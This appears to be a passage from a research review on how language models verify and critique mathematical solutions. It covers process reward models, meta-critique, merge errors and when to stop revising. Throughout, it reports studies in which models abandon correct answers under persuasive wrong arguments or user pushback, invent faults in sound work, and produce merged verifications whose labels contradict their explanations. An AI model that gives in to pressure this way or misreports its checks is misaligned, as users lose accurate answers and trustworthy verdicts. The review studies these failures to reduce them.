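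These gains are in solved puzzles, each of which had a complete and exact test. A written mathematical solution usually has no such test. A program can recompute 1.0175²⁰ and reject 1.419067, but it can't determine whether a proof has justified a claim in ordinary prose. A proof checker such as Lean can test the claim once someone has translated it into formal language, but the translation may be wrong. Tools are therefore most useful when a verification has accepted a false calculation.

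### Reference answers

A reference answer can supply knowledge that both the verifier and the critic lack. In *ScalePRM*, PRMs trained on verifications written with access to the correct final answer scored 2.5 to 3.4 points higher than those trained on single-pass data. However, Rahman and colleagues suspect that the answer also anchored the verifier on the outcome. They do not report how often this happened. Comparing the verifier's labels with their hand annotations, separately for solutions with right and wrong final answers, would show whether they are right.

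A full reference solution lets the critic compare steps as well as the answer, which is how the teacher in Wu and Raghunathan's method finds errors. But it could mislead a critic when the attempted solution uses a different but valid method. Results from outside mathematics suggest this risk is real. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single right answer but hurt them on news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable. Showing the judge a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article.

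## Errors that critique and merging introduce

Revision can also make a correct verdict wrong. This often starts with a critique of a fault that isn't there, but merging can introduce errors too.

### Invented faults

Asking a model to look for faults makes it more likely to report some, even in sound work. If the first verification accepts all ten steps of a correct solution, the critique prompt in *ScalePRM* has the model consider, for each step, whether the verification missed an error. Because every step is already labeled correct, the model can only change labels to incorrect, and any such change is a false alarm.

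*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) warns that a model asked for three specific flaws in its own output may list three points of style instead of real errors, though the paper does not measure this effect. The *ScalePRM* prompt does not require a set number of flaws and lets the model confirm a verification, so it should put less pressure on the model to invent faults.

There is no before-and-after measurement for verifiers, so the closest evidence comes from models that review their own solutions. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejected 18 of its own correct solutions, while gpt-oss-20b rejected one.

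Weak models seem especially prone to finding errors that aren't there. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark in which models use software tools, reports that poor performers often mistake a correct step for an error. Yang and colleagues had an untrained Qwen2.5-7B critique its own solutions to 500 MATH problems and revise the ones it rejected. It changed 13 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 4 wrong answers, so accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. When their trained critic reviewed the same solutions, revision corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones.

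Training can also make a model slightly too critical. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model critiques each step as it solves a problem. After training that rewarded accurate critiques, the share of steps it flagged as wrong rose from 11% to 23%, while the true share was 19%, so at least 4 of every 23 flags were false alarms.

Stronger models have the same problem when few of their answers are wrong. In *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), models checked their own answers and revised the ones they rejected. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with 94.8% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, and only about 15% of the answers it rejected were wrong. One round of revision lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points.

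Rejecting a correct answer does no harm if the model then gives the same answer again, so a low damage rate does not show that the critic is accurate. When Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the output of computer programs, only 16% of the answers it rejected were wrong, yet correction raised its accuracy by 0.9 points. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejected 18 correct answers, then kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, it would have ended with 43 right answers instead of 58, fewer than the 52 it started with.

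Meta-critique probably has less of this protection. The merge prompt tells the model to correct whatever errors are listed in the critique, and changing a label takes much less work than finding a new answer to a problem.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones, in all five pairings of models. Missed errors may therefore be more common than invented ones, although these counts also depend on how many of the answers were wrong. A detailed argument does not guarantee that a fault is real, because judges in the same experiments usually gave detailed reasons when they rejected a right answer. On grid puzzles, for example, they typically worked out a slightly wrong rule.

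Measuring false alarms also requires reliable labels. In *RAudit* (2026), two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, scored the same responses to 1,000 questions about causal claims. Critique could appear to help a model under one judge and harm it under the other. For mathematics, human step labels or exact calculations would avoid this problem.

### Giving way to an argument

The model could reject a wrong critique during the merge, but experiments on pushback show how often models fail to reject arguments against a correct answer.

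Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They had a model write a one- to ten-sentence argument for a wrong option. In a fresh session, a model answered the question without seeing the argument. If it answered correctly, it then read the argument and answered again. They told it only that the reasoning supported another choice, and included no complaint from a user. In a second version, they also told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session.

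The table shows how often models abandoned a right answer.

| Model | Source of argument not stated | Argument described as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Every model abandoned right answers more often when the argument was described as its own, by 7.1 points on average. Actual authorship had a smaller effect. With ten-sentence arguments, models abandoned 50.2% of their right answers after reading their own arguments and 48.6% after reading other models'. The models hardest to sway also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. A strong model's mistaken critique could therefore be unusually hard to reject, even though the model resists arguments better than most.

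Longer arguments had no consistent effect. They swayed Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B about 10 points more often, but the differences for the three most stable models were small enough to be due to chance.

The rate varied widely by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 80.8% for moral disputes but 20.9% for elementary mathematics, 25.8% for high-school mathematics and 30.4% for college mathematics. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that models can check formal problems more easily, which is encouraging for mathematical verification.

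### Telling correction from capitulation

*Who Flips?* covers only right answers and wrong arguments, so it can't show whether the same models would accept a good argument. Lee measured both kinds of change in the experiment on reply length. Longer replies also mostly increased real correction for a larger model and another set of questions:

| | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
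| Damage rate, up to 96 tokens | 13.0% | 3.6% |
| Damage rate, up to 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 3.6% |
| Repair rate, up to 96 tokens | 21.8% | 21.3% |
| Repair rate, up to 1,024 tokens | 43.1% | 49.6% |
| Change in accuracy, up to 96 tokens | −2.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Change in accuracy, up to 1,024 tokens | +3.8 points | +3.9 points |

With the 1,024-token limit, Qwen3-4B dropped 38.7% of its right answers when its reply was cut off, compared with 12.4% when the reply finished. The cut-off is probably only part of the cause, because harder questions may both need longer replies and produce more errors.

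Qwen3-4B sometimes abandoned right answers even when it was confident in them. With long replies, it still did so for 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied how models behave when they change an answer. They replayed conversations containing a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then replayed them without that line. Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again, so the effect of the pushback is the difference between the two rates of change. The study covers eleven models and about 760,000 replays.

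On moral questions, the ranking of the models depended on how the user pushed back. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points.

Because arithmetic questions have known answers, Huang and Zhang could tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or giving in to the user. The models had to track a counter through many rounds of simple updates and say whether it ended above a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by recalculating. It showed calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil forms of pushback, and at least 84.6% of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user stated the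 opposite opinion, the model was 51 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

Under the same pushback, Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculations, and it was 16.5 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. For both models, a single flip rate would count abandoning a right answer the same as abandoning a wrong one.

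Pushback also made models answer "no" more often on the arithmetic questions, both when asked whether a statement was true and when asked the opposite. The balance between "yes" and "no" answers shifted by 13.5 points when the opinion was stated fairly confidently and by 19.5 points when it was stated with certainty. A verification also ends with a yes-or-no question, so a similar shift would produce false alarms. The effect may be smaller in meta-critique, because the model labels every step before it answers that question.

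### From pushback to self-critique

These flip rates are closer to an estimate of how often a wrong critique does damage, and they do not give a damage rate for meta-critique as a whole. In *Who Flips?*, the researchers required every argument to support a wrong answer. In meta-critique, the model is prompted to give an honest assessment, so many of its critiques of sound verifications should also be sound.

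The damage rate from wrong critiques is the product of two numbers:

d = e × m

Suppose one right verdict in ten receives a wrong objection, and the merge accepts 20% to 30% of those objections and changes the verdict. Revision then makes 2% to 3% of the right verdicts wrong. The 20% to 30% is roughly the range for mathematics in *Who Flips?*, but the one in ten is an assumption, and nobody has measured either rate for meta-critique.

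Merging may produce better or worse results than *Who Flips?* reports. Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, and a model that can reason at length may reject more bad arguments. The merge prompt also doesn't attribute the critique to the model, which should help slightly. But *Who Flips?* leaves the model free to keep its answer, while the merge prompt presents the critique as a source of corrections.

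The pushback in Lee's experiments is less like a critique, because it comes from a user and gives no reason. The finding about reply length should apply to critiques more easily, since any judge needs enough tokens to finish checking. This means giving the critique a generous token limit and discarding it if it hits that limit before finishing.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that use tools to gather evidence and sometimes reverse a correct verdict after a cue. It sorts these reversals by cause: the judge asserts a fact that its evidence doesn't support, skips a decisive check it made the first time, or reinterprets the same evidence, for example by applying a stricter standard. Applying these categories to meta-critique would show whether false alarms come mainly from bad calculations or from the model becoming stricter about omissions.

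### Faults of the merge

Merging can introduce errors by accepting a bad critique or spoiling a good one. In Tanveer's experiment, the solver had to act on a written critique. The table shows the results after reviewers correctly rejected a wrong solution.

| Result of the revision | After self-review | After review by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 9 | 12 |
| Same wrong answer | 9 | 3 |
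| Different wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Total | 41 | 27 |

Revision can introduce more kinds of error in step labels than in the verdict, which has only two possible values. The merged verification may correctly label the solution as flawed but mark the wrong step as incorrect. It may also correct the label on the step with the error but leave the labels on later steps that depend on it unchanged.

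Tanveer describes an earlier experiment on 4,181 olympiad problems in which a better reviewer led to worse answers. Its objections were more precise than those from a group discussion (0.861 against 0.644), but they were less likely to affect the final answer. Testing the critique alone would therefore not be enough to predict how good the revised verification will be.

A merged text can also contradict its own labels. In an example from Yang and colleagues, their trained critic checks a solution for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. The solution gives 3, but the right answer is 1, since 2⁴ = 16 leaves a remainder of 1 and 2⁸ is the square of 2⁴. Its third step takes the product of the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ to be the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺².

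The critic approves the pattern and objects that the step misuses it to conclude that 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, but still labels the step correct. It then adds a note that the "final conclusion is wrong", so a reader can't tell whether the step passed.

The objection is also misplaced, because the mistaken conclusion about 2⁸ comes in the fifth step, not the third. The critic misses a real error in the third step, where the pattern is false. For n = 0, the remainders are 1 and 2 and their product is 2, but 2² leaves a remainder of 4. The critic reports the fourth step as the first error, while a strict marker would choose the third.

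The critic wrote this verification in a single pass after learning from merged texts, so the example doesn't show how often merging causes contradictions. Lee saw a similar mismatch in OLMo-2 7B. When the model gave long replies to MMLU questions, it opened about 80% of them with a concession but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

A program can easily reject a verification whose verdict contradicts its step labels. Detecting a label that contradicts its explanation is harder, because it requires understanding the explanation. Such contradictions matter little to a PRM trained only on the labels, but a PRM trained on the explanations as well could learn to give labels that don't follow from its reasoning.

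### Disagreement that the reader cannot see

The merge prompt in *ScalePRM* requires text that reads as if the model wrote it in one go, so the final verification does not show whether the critique disagreed with the first version. A later reader therefore cannot use that disagreement as a sign of doubt.

Suppose a verifier labels 1,000 steps, 760 of them correctly. Revision repairs 25% of the wrong labels and damages 5% of the right ones:

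| | Labels | Wrong after revision | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by revision | 98 | 38 | 39% |
| Left unchanged | 902 | 180 | 20% |

With these invented rates, a changed label is about twice as likely to be wrong as an unchanged one, even though revision improves accuracy overall. Someone who checked 98 changed labels would find 38 errors, compared with about 21 in a random sample of the same size. However, the merged text doesn't show which labels were changed.

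The writing style also hides natural signs of doubt. In *Who Flips?*, models that hedged more in their first answers were more likely to abandon them later. Hedging in a verification might be equally informative, but the merge prompt instructs the model to use reflective phrases even if the critique confirmed every label. A phrase such as "let me check this again" may then give no indication of how certain the model was.

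Voting in *ScalePRM* has the same drawback. A step that passed by nine votes to seven looks the same in the selected verification as one that passed unanimously. For both methods, Rahman and colleagues could store the intermediate results separately, without changing the training text, and use them to discard or down-weight disputed examples, but they report no test of this.

### Further rounds

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed results on whether a second round of correction helps. They tested four models on six sets of problems. In each round, the model checked its answer and revised it only if it judged the answer incorrect. The table shows the change from initial accuracy, averaged over the models.

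| Task | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | +7.8 points | +11.0 points |
| Meeting planning | +6.5 points | +9.1 points |
| LiveBench reasoning | +4.2 points | +6.2 points |
| MATH | +0.5 points | +1.4 points |
| AIME | +0.8 points | +1.3 points |
| Predicting program output | +5.3 points | +6.3 points |

The second round improved accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and task, made no difference in four and lowered it in three. The first round usually helped more. Both rounds had small effects in mathematics. The AIME set has only 60 problems, so one answer changes a model's score by 1.7 points.

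Chen and colleagues also tested longer loops in a system that revises many solutions and then takes a vote. With total computation held constant, gains on the planning tasks tapered off after four rounds.

These are all revised solutions. A planner can fix one broken constraint in the first round and another in the second, so repeated revision can keep improving a solution. A second change to a verdict, however, can only restore the original. Step labels fall in between, since a later round could catch an error in a step that the first critique missed.

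In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which provides the closest results on repeated judgment, levels of critique beyond the first slightly lowered Gemma2 9B's accuracy. However, the model was choosing among several answers rather than revising a verdict.

### Requiring a checkable reason

One remedy is to let the merge change a label only if the critique gives a reason that can be checked independently. Just telling the model to have a reason may not work. When Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without one, its damage rate fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%. But its replies were limited to 96 tokens, which left little room to work out a reason.

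Showing calculations seems more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usually right when it recalculated under pushback, while Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always gave in when it showed no calculations. A written calculation can also help a model keep a correct answer. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 correct answers to defend. Pushback raised the rate at which it abandoned them by 17 to 32 percentage points when the answers contained only a value and a verdict, but by only 4 to 6 points when they included the full calculation.

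When Huang and Zhang inserted an error into one round, however, the false calculation made Sonnet 4.6 more likely to defend the wrong answer against a dispute. The model still corrected the error in 57% of replies under one form of dispute and 38% under the other, while it abandoned the true calculation in only 6% and 4%. It was also unclear whether the calculation protected correct answers on a new set of problems, so these results may not generalise.

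It is therefore safer for another process to check the reason. A program can repeat a disputed calculation before the merge changes the label. If the objection is to a proof, a separate model call could judge that one claim. Nie and colleagues found this easier for gpt-oss-120b than judging a whole solution.

### Keeping the first verdict until something confirms the critique

A stricter rule would overturn the first verdict only if two critiques reject it. Suppose each critique rejects 40% of wrong verdicts and 5% of right ones, and the two err independently. The rule would then overturn 16% of wrong verdicts instead of 40%, and 0.25% of right ones instead of 5%.

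| Initial accuracy | Change with one critique | Change if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | +5.8 points | +3.7 points |
| 90% | −0.5 points | +1.4 points |

The rule helps when the verifier is usually right, but it discards useful repairs when the first verdicts are poor. In practice, two critiques by the same model will share some errors, so confirmation would remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests. It might also discard fewer useful repairs, because the second critic can test a specific claim instead of searching for the error again.

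Existing systems provide some support for confirming reported faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses a majority of several meta-verifications to decide whether a reported fault is real, and Chen and colleagues found that voting among several self-checks could make self-checking more accurate. Neither result isolates the effect of confirmation on revised verdicts.

Using the model's internal state to decide when to keep an answer has worked less well. Lee used this state to predict whether a first answer was right, then altered the model's activations to make it less likely to change answers predicted to be right. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the correct answers to identify which first answers were right. The models answered without reasoning in this test, but the gap shows that the gain depends heavily on identifying right first answers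 accurately.

### When to stop

Many revision procedures stop once the model accepts its own work. The critique prompt in *Double-Checker* (2025), which trains reasoning models to improve their solutions, tells the model to stop if it judges its solution correct and to revise it otherwise. Chen and colleagues use the same rule. The equivalent in meta-critique would be to skip the merge if the critique confirms every label. This would save the call with the longest prompt and prevent the merge from introducing contradictions into a verification that needed no correction.

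The rule works only if the critique is accurate. A critique that reports a nonexistent error still triggers a revision, which is how Gemini 2.5 Flash lost accuracy on MATH despite the rule. If the critique misses a real error, the process ends too early. On the same problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro detected 62% of its wrong answers, so the other 38% would pass the first check and not be revised.

Capping the number of rounds limits computation but doesn't determine which verdict to keep. If a yes-or-no verdict changes back to its original value, that would be a natural point to stop, because the model has then produced arguments for both verdicts. A person, a program or a different model could then settle the disputed step.
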